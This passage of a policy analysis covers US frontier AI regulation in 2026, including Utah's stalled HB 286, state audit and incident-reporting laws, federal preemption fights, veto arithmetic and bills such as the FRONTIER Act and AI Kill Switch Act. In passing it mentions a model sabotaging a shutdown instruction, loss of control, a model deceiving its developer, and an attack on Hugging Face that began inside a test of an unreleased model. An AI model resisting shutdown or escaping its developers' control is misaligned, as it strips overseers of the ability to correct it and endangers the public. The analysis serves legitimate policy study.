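Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored Utah's House Bill 286 of 2026 in a legislature that Republicans control. The bill applied to developers about as large as those covered by the Democratic states' laws, and it set penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), a January substitute text of the bill, also required child-protection plans for chatbots with at least a million monthly users. It did not require an audit, and it gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does.

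The Utah bill was stricter than all three enacted laws in what it counted as a critical safety incident. The laws count the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if someone is killed or injured, but Utah's bill required no injury. It also covered a loss of control that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. An event like the Hugging Face attack might have qualified as such a loss of control, though lawyers could have argued about how much the risk had increased.

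Utah's HB 286 had unanimous support in committee, according to PYMNTS. On 12 February 2026, the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Model Republic's newsletter article *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that officials had also told Fiefia that no changes would make it acceptable. Days later, the Utah House's Republican majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote. The Speaker said legislators would keep studying the bill and that he understood the administration's concerns, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

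Utah's Republicans continued to pursue other AI regulations. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) describes separate bills on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots that were still advancing later that month. Governor Spencer Cox also argued that states should protect children from AI's harms. Pressure from the national party seems to have had the most effect on the bill aimed at frontier developers.

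Utah had no more party competition than Illinois, since a single party controlled each state. They differed in that Illinois's Democratic governor could gain by defying the White House, while Utah's Republican leaders risked a fight with their own president. That risk is *c* in the politicians' dilemma, the penalty a party faces for backing strict rules. At least 12 Republican senators in Illinois were willing to risk the same fight, but Democrats could pass the bill without them, so the White House had little to gain by pressing them. In Utah, Republican votes would decide whether the bill passed. One bill cannot establish a general rule, especially as some legislators may have had doubts before the memo arrived.

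### Each law goes further, but within limits

New York copied most of California's law and added faster reporting. Illinois copied much of the same text and added an audit requirement and stronger whistleblower protection. Each state appears to have treated the previous law as a minimum, except that New York's law lacks whistleblower protection.

But the RAISE Act as passed and Illinois's HB 4705 went further than the laws that followed them, and SB 1047 never became law. This pattern suggests that the states are converging on what the largest developers will accept. The audit requirement is consistent with both a ratchet and this convergence, since it made Illinois's law stricter than the others but had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence of a ratchet would be a heavy duty that became law even though all the large developers opposed it. SB 1047's liability provisions and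 the RAISE Act's release ban were heavier than anything in the enacted laws, but governors blocked both.

Copying another state's law makes it easier both to weaken a bill and to strengthen one. Hochul used copying to weaken New York's RAISE Act, while the bill's sponsors used the copied text as a base to build on. A legislator who borrows text saves months of drafting and can tell nervous colleagues that companies already comply with the same rules. An earlier Illinois bill, *SB3312*, assigned a state technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions, as California's law does. Copying also spreads drafting mistakes, such as the narrow definition of an incident.

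When a state copies another state's law, complying with it can also be cheaper for developers. Larkfield, the invented developer, pays $5 million for its first yearly audit. If a second state asks for the same report, the extra cost might be $100,000, so Larkfield has little reason to fight the law. If the second state required different tests, they could cost Larkfield another $5 million. On this reasoning, a duty that one state adopts should spread fairly easily in the same form, while developers would resist variations much harder. Illinois's law allows for a common standard by letting developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if that rule includes comparable audits. It also bars Illinois cities from writing their own frontier rules.

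California took a milder step towards audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent organisations assess AI models, much like the private certifiers Ball proposed. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bills. A California Assembly analysis lists safety groups among SB 813's supporters and technology trade associations among its opponents. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31–7 in January, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*.

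SB 813 does little by itself to make frontier rules stricter, because developers can ignore the voluntary scheme. California once delayed mandatory audits partly because there were too few auditors. The two laws could help the profession grow, which would make it harder for legislators to call audits impractical. But companies could also cite the voluntary scheme as proof that a mandatory one was unnecessary. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that laws like SB 315 might be a "springboard" to stronger rules or might lock in modest ones for years.

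More states are now in a position to pass frontier AI bills. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. If those states copy Illinois's audit requirement and one of them adds a duty that OpenAI and Anthropic both oppose, the ratchet will look much more likely. If they adopt SB 53 with few changes or wait for Congress, convergence will look like the better explanation.

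## The contest over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress can override any of these state laws with a federal one. President Trump and Republican leaders have tried to do so since 2025. Much of the AI industry supports them because it wants a single national law, as carmakers did in the 1960s. By December 2026, no such bill had passed.

Unlike a stalemate, preemption can leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The effect depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their rules and adds no federal ones, so Illinois's yearly audit would disappear. A federal ceiling that required two audits a year would at first be stricter than Illinois's rule, but Illinois could not add to it later, as it could under a federal floor.

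### Two defeats in Congress

The first attempt at preemption was a moratorium that, as originally written, would have stopped states from enforcing any AI laws for ten years (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*). Its sponsors later shortened it to five years and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband grants, so a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. Neither version included a federal safety rule to replace the state laws.

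Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, which means at least 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted against a provision their leaders wanted.

That number exaggerates how many Republicans firmly opposed preemption. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats and needed only four Republicans to defeat the moratorium. After Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, other Republicans may have seen no point in defending an unpopular provision that was about to lose. Republican leaders were trying again within five months, which suggests they thought they could still win many of those votes.

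The dissenters' reasons had little to do with catastrophic risk. Lima-Strong reports that many opponents did not want to override states on child safety and copyright. Republican governors and other state officials also objected that residents would be largely unprotected. Blackburn wanted a federal law protecting children first. In March 2026 she released her own draft of a national AI law, which generally followed the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, according to Alston & Bird. So she seems to have objected to the terms of the 2025 deal more than to the idea of a national standard. The 99–1 vote is good evidence that Republicans would not remove state laws without something in return, but it shows little about whether they wanted strict frontier rules.

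In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said his chamber was "looking at" adding a moratorium to the yearly defence bill. Republicans had not publicly settled its terms, so it was unclear what they would offer in return. This time they needed 60 votes in the Senate. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Congress left it out of the bill after substantial resistance from both parties, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026).

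### Pressure from the White House

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump told his officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
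- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that passed no such laws or agreed not to enforce them during the grant.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
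- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

Of these measures, only the disclosure standard might have replaced the duties in a law like California's SB 53. The others offered states relief from a threat. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, but told them not to propose displacing state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI. The child safety exception addressed one of the main objections to the moratorium.

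Colorado offers some evidence that the pressure worked. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which targeted algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But the state may have had other reasons to rewrite its law, and the original was not a frontier law. New York and Illinois both completed frontier laws after the order.

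The FTC voted 2–0 in July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's original act. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework with 27 recommendations. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and create a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

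In return, the White House offered privacy protections and age checks for AI services that children are likely to use, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It offered less on copyright, telling Congress to let the courts decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) reports that the administration also wanted existing agencies to oversee AI. The offer had something for senators worried about children but very little for those who wanted audits of frontier models.

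### A stricter offer from the House

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, offered much more. It would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, meaning whatever a developer did before deploying it. States could still regulate how people use AI, enforce general laws and let people sue under the common law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

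The bipartisan draft would have preempted the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Trahan's office said it would "federalize". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have preempted California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's law on watermarks.

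Large developers would have had to publish safety plans covering both internal use of their models and public releases. They would also have had to hire federally licensed auditors to inspect them twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these auditors would judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate, which Illinois's auditors don't do.

Fines could have reached $1 million a day. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, would gain $23 million by skipping its safety test. If a court counted 30 days of violation, the maximum fine would be $30 million. With an 80% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $24 million, just enough to deter the company.

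The draft's incident reporting rules were weaker than those in New York's law. Developers would have had 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But overall, the draft would have required more of frontier developers than any state did. Its sponsors also wanted to give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would license the auditors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put the center's existing budget at $15 million.

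Even so, safety groups opposed it. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Public First network, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. States could not have responded to new dangers for three years, and the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired along with the ban. The ban also covered state laws on developing ordinary models, even though most of the new federal duties did not apply to those models.

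Some conservatives objected as well. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), they expected technology companies to use the ban to challenge other state laws in court.

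Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That wording could block further duties without repealing existing ones. The bill would not affect state laws that protect minors or rules for companies that only use AI.

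The sponsors also added an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer's own staff were using it. Breaking such an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. California, New York and Illinois have no such power. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

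### The bargain in numbers

Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and state rules stand at 5. If complying with several differing sets of rules burdens firms as much as 2 more points of strictness, they would accept a uniform federal law with a strictness of up to 7. Opponents of preemption refuse anything below the 5 they already have, so a deal is possible anywhere between 5 and 7. A federal law at 6, for example, would give the public a stricter rule and still reduce firms' total burden by a point.

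Now suppose everyone expects state rules to reach 7 within three years. Firms then expect a burden of 9 and would accept a federal law of up to 9, while opponents refuse anything below 7. Both limits have risen by 2, so a law at 6, which would have satisfied everyone before, is now too weak for opponents. Safety groups may have rejected the June draft, although it was stricter than existing state laws, because they were comparing it with the laws they hoped to win by 2029.

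The two sides may also disagree about how strict state rules will become. If firms expect them to stay at 5 and opponents expect them to reach 8, firms will accept no more than 7 and opponents no less than 8. They then cannot reach a deal, even though each side's position is reasonable given its forecast.

A president who refuses anything above 4 also prevents a deal. Firms and opponents could agree on a law at 6, but he would veto it, and opponents would rather keep the state rules at 5 than accept the law at 4 that he would sign. When the June draft came out, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. That scepticism would have made the draft difficult to enact even if every Democrat had liked it.

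The president can try to lower his opponents' limit. If they believe his lawsuits have a 40% chance of overturning the state rules, the strictness they can expect falls from 5 to 3. They might then accept a law between 3 and 4. On this view, the litigation task force is useful to Trump even before it wins a case, provided his opponents think it might win. If judges begin to rule for the states, his opponents will take the threat less seriously and their limit will rise again.

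The president can also offer senators something besides frontier rules, such as a children's privacy law. If that law is worth 1 point to some senators who oppose preemption, they would accept frontier rules at 4, and with enough of them he could get his deal. Senators concerned mainly about catastrophe would gain nothing from the privacy law and would still refuse.

A floor, by contrast, doesn't give firms the uniform law they want. If Congress set a floor at 5 and three states went to 7, firms would still face different rules in different states. They might save something if weaker state laws disappeared, but probably much less than 2 points. A strict floor would therefore have to pass without much industry support.

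### The best case for one national law

The case for federal regulation is strongest for catastrophic risks. A model built in California can cause harm in every state, and people in Mississippi should not have to depend on California's legislature, which they cannot vote for. The federal government can also hire specialists, use classified intelligence and negotiate with other countries more easily than a state attorney general can. Representative Doug Fiefia of Utah, a strong defender of state authority, agrees that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

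A single standard would also save money that firms now spend on lawyers and duplicate reports. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says differing rules are especially hard on small companies and could make some services withdraw from certain states. He cites online safety law, where a company may have to verify users' ages while facing limits on the personal information it needs to do so.

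Industry's main estimate is less convincing. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but few concerned frontier models. The three frontier laws share much of their text, so the added burden of complying with all three may be well below the 2 points in the example.

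### The best case for state authority

States have acted while Congress has not. They can try different rules and correct mistakes, such as the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, before the whole country adopts those rules. Fiefia called a three-year freeze "a lifetime in AI". Two years before the July attack, few legislators would have thought to regulate a company's internal tests.

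State laws also insure against a federal failure. If Congress passes a strict ceiling and a later administration doesn't enforce it, developers face no effective rule unless states can still act. The June draft partly met this concern by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard. But states could not have tightened that standard, and Congress often leaves technology laws unchanged for years. The threat of new state laws also gives developers a reason to support federal ones, and a long-lasting ceiling would remove that reason.

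Direct conflicts between state and federal law are less of a problem than they sound. Alan Butler of EPIC argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts settle the remaining conflicts under ordinary rules. That would give firms much, but not all, of the consistency they want. But California's rules could still change products used everywhere, including by people who can't vote there. A federal floor eases that problem only for people who want more protection, because those who think California's rules are too strict would still have to live with their effects.

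For frontier models, the case for state regulation is clearly stronger than the case for a moratorium, which would remove protection without replacing it. The choice between state regulation and a strict federal law with money for enforcement is much closer, and depends mostly on how quickly one expects the dangers to change.

### The position after the midterms

The November elections made a broad federal ceiling on state AI laws less likely. More states can now pass frontier laws, so opponents of preemption expect stricter rules if they wait. Firms also have more reason to accept a strict national law. Trump has shown no sign of accepting one, so the laws that firms and opponents of preemption could agree on are now further from the strictest law he would accept.

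On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her office has not published the full text. If the federal law and a state law were each stricter on a different point, someone would have to decide which was more protective.

The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. A bill without his support would better suit her party but be less likely to attract Republican senators.

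Republicans control Congress until January, so they have one more chance to attach preemption to a must-pass bill. Congress needs a new spending bill by 11 December, when government funding runs out, and it is also working on the annual defence bill. Republicans failed to attach preemption in similar circumstances a year earlier, and the Senate's 60-vote rule still applies to both bills.

The executive order remains in force whatever happens in those weeks. From January, Democrats could try a tactic identified by Jones Walker, using spending bills to stop the Justice Department from paying for lawsuits against state AI laws. State legislators are not waiting for the result. Fiefia, who unseated a Republican state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote, plans to reintroduce in Utah the frontier bill that the White House called unfixable.

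## What Congress can enact against a presidential veto

The election gave Democrats control of Congress, but not enough votes to make AI law without Republicans. On 3 December a recount in Minnesota confirmed the Democrats' 260th House seat, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans have 173 seats and are the favourites in two Louisiana runoffs on 12 December. Democrats will control 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

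| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

A veto override is harder in the Senate, where Democrats need votes from a quarter of Republicans. In the House they need votes from about 17% of Republicans, assuming Republicans win both runoffs.

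Absences make a veto easier to override, because an override takes two-thirds of the senators who vote. If 16 Republican senators stayed away, the 56 Democrats could override a veto by themselves. A Republican who wanted an AI law could therefore help without voting against President Trump, though Trump would surely notice the absence. Staying away wouldn't help end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes however many senators turn up.

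### Whose vote decides

Suppose Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, and Republican senators are ranked by how strict a frontier AI bill they would accept, starting with the strictest. The fourth would vote for yearly audits and the eleventh only for incident reports, while Trump would sign neither. If Trump had no veto, Democrats could pass the audits with the first four Republicans, who would give them the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding his veto takes 67 votes, so Democrats also need the eleventh Republican, and incident reports are the most that can become law. If that senator won't vote to override Trump, neither measure can become law.

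A senator may also vote for a bill and then refuse to override the veto, because an override rebukes the president more directly. Counting a bill's Republican supporters therefore overstates the votes for an override.

Sponsors can also lose Democrats by making a bill milder. If five Democratic senators reject the version that the eleventh Republican would accept, the sponsors need 16 Republicans instead of 11, and the sixteenth may want an even milder bill. There may be no bill that is strict enough for those Democrats and mild enough for the Republicans whose votes are needed.

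Senate talks in September 2026 suggest that Trump was a bigger obstacle than the filibuster. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Republican leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz were discussing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government sought to block a model's release. With the Republican leader involved, the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster looked possible. But Trump said the government's existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

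Democrats could instead write a bill that Trump would be willing to sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might be wise to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he doubted this would satisfy their constituents. A law built on that framework would probably address children's safety or electricity prices and change little about frontier developers' duties.

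### Why bills can get stricter while the law stays the same

A sponsor who expects a veto can ask for more than she would want to see enacted. Suppose a mild bill would earn her 5 points of credit with voters whether or not it passed, but lose her 3 if it became law, perhaps because donors left or a local company cut jobs. A strict bill would earn her 8 points and lose her 10 if it became law. If either bill were certain to pass, she would gain 2 points from the mild one and lose 2 from the strict one. If each had only a 10% chance, the mild bill would be worth 4.7 points to her and the strict one 7. In this example, if both bills have the same chance of passing, the strict one is the better choice whenever that chance is below about 43%.

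This logic of position-taking applies to Republicans too. A Republican in a close district can co-sponsor an AI bill and rely on Trump to stop it. The law firm WilmerHale expects many federal AI bills in 2027, partly because lawmakers want "to show that they are taking AI-related risks seriously" (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

But proposals can get stricter for reasons other than position-taking. The attack on Hugging Face gave legislators new evidence, and a sponsor may open with a strict demand to trade part of it away. She may also be preparing a text for a president who would sign it in 2029. Position-taking is the better explanation when a sponsor makes no effort to win the votes she lacks, leaves the details vague, or turns down a compromise that could pass.

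### Four proposals

| Proposal | Main duties | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, obedience to emergency orders | Three Republicans and three Democrats at introduction | Before two House committees; Lori Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow or stop a model, incident reports, obedience to shutdown orders | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Before the House Homeland Security Committee |
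| Cantwell framework | Federal standards, audits before release, incident reports | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Outline only |
| CLAIM Act | Liability for harm that AI systems cause | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Discussion draft |

The original FRONTIER Act looks like a serious attempt to make law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six original sponsors, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. According to a summary by BillTrack50, large developers would need yearly independent audits, and the very largest would also need continuing assessments by federally licensed verifiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says these verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model.

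The sponsors also tried to advance the bill. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, prompted by the Hugging Face attack (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican, hoped for a hearing in November and talked of combining the act with 11 bills from the same package for a House vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

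Trahan's November rewrite is harder to interpret. It would let states keep stricter laws and would add duties for developers, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to it. The Democrats' larger majority does not remove the need for Trump's signature or for Republican votes, so a version that loses Republicans is less likely to become law. The rewrite fits position-taking, but it also fits bargaining, because industry most wants her to give up states' right to set stricter rules.

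The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their developer at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers for an order, including a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, so they might first order the company to disable one capability. The company would carry out the order because the bill gives the government no access to the company's servers.

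A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, expects its new model to earn $600 million in a year, or about $1.6 million a day. The fines would be about twelve times what it expects to earn by keeping the model running, making them a much stronger deterrent than the fines in the state laws.

However, the bill might not cover an event like the one that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The revenue threshold may leave another gap. Read literally, it would exempt Larkfield's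 model until the year after its sales passed $500 million, unless regulators counted earlier versions as the same system.

Despite the bill's memorable name, the gap in its coverage seems more likely to reflect hurried drafting than position-taking. The bill has a Republican co-sponsor, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive. It would also give a strong power to an administration that Democrats distrust, which would be a strange proposal to make just to win credit with Democratic voters.

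Cantwell's six-part framework is too vague for anyone to judge its strictness. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write safety standards, and auditors would check that developers met them before releasing a model (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The National Law Review describes the standards as enforceable, while Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes NIST's role because the agency usually issues voluntary guidance. Proposing an outline that appeals to people who want opposite things carries little political risk. But Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, where she could soon hold hearings on a full bill.

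Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Trahan released the draft without a Republican sponsor on 7 October, the same day as Cantwell's framework and less than four weeks before the election. The timing suggests position-taking, but a liability bill could still win Republican votes. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed a similar right to sue over hacking by AI agents. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian group, suggests that Congress clarify who pays when an agent causes harm. It notes that employers are liable for harm their staff cause at work, but not for the same harm caused by an AI agent.

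Stricter proposals are better explained as position-taking. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to require congressional approval for any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released it a month before the election as an outline that did not define "AI company". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a new safety agency. Neither proposal has a realistic chance of becoming law while Trump is president. Their sponsors may still sincerely want them, and the proposals may make an audit law look moderate.

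Congress has enacted none of this. In mid-September the House had yet to vote on any of the 11 bills in Obernolte's package, and senators left for the election recess without a comprehensive AI bill. Any bill that doesn't pass by 3 January, when this Congress ends, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The accord and the June order

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to their models for examination (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Jones Walker describes the order as directing officials to develop a voluntary framework with the developers. Early access can reveal a dangerous capability before a model is released. But a company can stop cooperating, and the administration can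 change the terms without asking Congress.

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, agreeing to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its main commitment, the audits, resembles a requirement in Illinois law but lacks that law's penalties.

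A pledge like this could make it easier to pass a law later. If Larkfield already pays $5 million a year for a voluntary audit, a law requiring the same audit would add almost nothing to its costs and would make its rivals pay too. Auditors would also gain experience, as with California's voluntary scheme. The accord allowed for future regulation, and Anthropic has since pitched its own draft bill to lawmakers, according to the Cato Institute.

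The pledge could also make a law seem unnecessary. Trump can cite it when he refuses to sign a bill, and a Republican senator can cite it when she votes to uphold his veto. It did not stop Democrats Cantwell and Trahan from releasing their proposals eight days later. The pledge probably reduces the pressure to pass a law mainly on the Republicans whose votes supporters need, which makes it an obstacle to legislation for now, even if it improves how companies behave.

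This could change if a company breaks its promise. Carmakers' unkept promises of voluntary progress helped turn Edmund Muskie against them before 1970. However, outsiders can't tell whether an AI company has kept its promise unless they can see what its auditors found.

### Hearings, subpoenas and spending bills

The new majority's committee chairs can investigate companies without Trump's consent by issuing subpoenas, which are legal demands for testimony or documents. WilmerHale expects the chairs to ask developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. They are also likely to examine whether the government's AI standards centre still has the staff and independence to evaluate models.

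House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than the usual ones in the state laws, but it is only a request. From January a committee could subpoena the records of an incident it had heard about. The committee couldn't use a subpoena to create a permanent reporting duty, and if a company defied the subpoena, the Justice Department might decline to prosecute.

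Democrats haven't settled who would lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, in line to become Speaker, said in October that a special House panel on AI was possible. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against it to protect their own authority. Committee authority also affects how legislation is written. Obernolte and Trahan split up their June draft because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees.

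Investigations may also focus on other subjects. Democrats have promised inquiries into chip exports, Nvidia and the White House's ties to industry, all of which could embarrass Trump more than a hearing about audit standards. But a hearing that uncovered a serious incident at a developer could increase pressure for a law. New incident reports might do the same, because public attention to AI rose after the disclosures of summer 2026.

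Congress could make binding AI rules by attaching them to bills it must pass. Suppose Trump values keeping the government open at 10 points and an audit requirement at minus 4. He would veto the audits alone but sign a spending bill that included them. But Democrats also want the government open, and he could threaten a veto if he thought they would give way first. Small provisions are therefore more likely to survive than large ones. Congress could pay for more technical staff at NIST, for example, or require reports on model testing as a condition of an agency's funding.

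Leaders of both parties in the House want limits on chip exports in this year's defence bill. These limits are the nearest Congress has to a veto-proof AI provision, but they aren't a rule for frontier developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from one Democrat and one Republican, comes a little closer to such a rule. It would have NIST write standards for identifying and controlling the AI agents an organisation uses. Jones Walker thinks agent security may be the easiest AI subject for a divided Congress to legislate on, because it builds on familiar ideas from cybersecurity. But these standards would do little to change how a developer tests a frontier model.

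Some advocates are more hopeful. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that public interest and new state laws had created "real dealmaking potential". The state laws give companies a reason to want a federal law, but the president would still have to sign any deal.

### Does the veto protect the country from bad rules?

The Cato Institute thinks the veto will do some good by blocking heavy-handed rules and pushing Congress towards narrow ones. It worries most that a president could use a power to shut down models to punish companies whose products he disliked. It wants clear thresholds for government action, such as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it wants officials to persuade a judge before they shut anything down.

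Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act also warn against legislating after a single incident. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine Reason that companies might do only what such a law required instead of competing on safety (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026)). The gap in the bill's coverage supports his concern about haste.

A president can veto any bill he dislikes, whether or not it is badly designed. Trump dismissed the need for new rules while Republican leaders were discussing a bill that included a role for the courts, the kind of safeguard Cato wants. Because the filibuster already stops proposals that only one party supports, the bills most likely to reach Trump's desk are those that some Republicans have helped to write.

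The veto also does not limit the White House discretion that worries Cato. Cato complains that the White House has applied its process for evaluating models unfairly and treated Anthropic badly. A law with clear thresholds and a right to go to court could restrain that process. As long as Trump vetoes such laws, companies have much less protection from him than from Congress.

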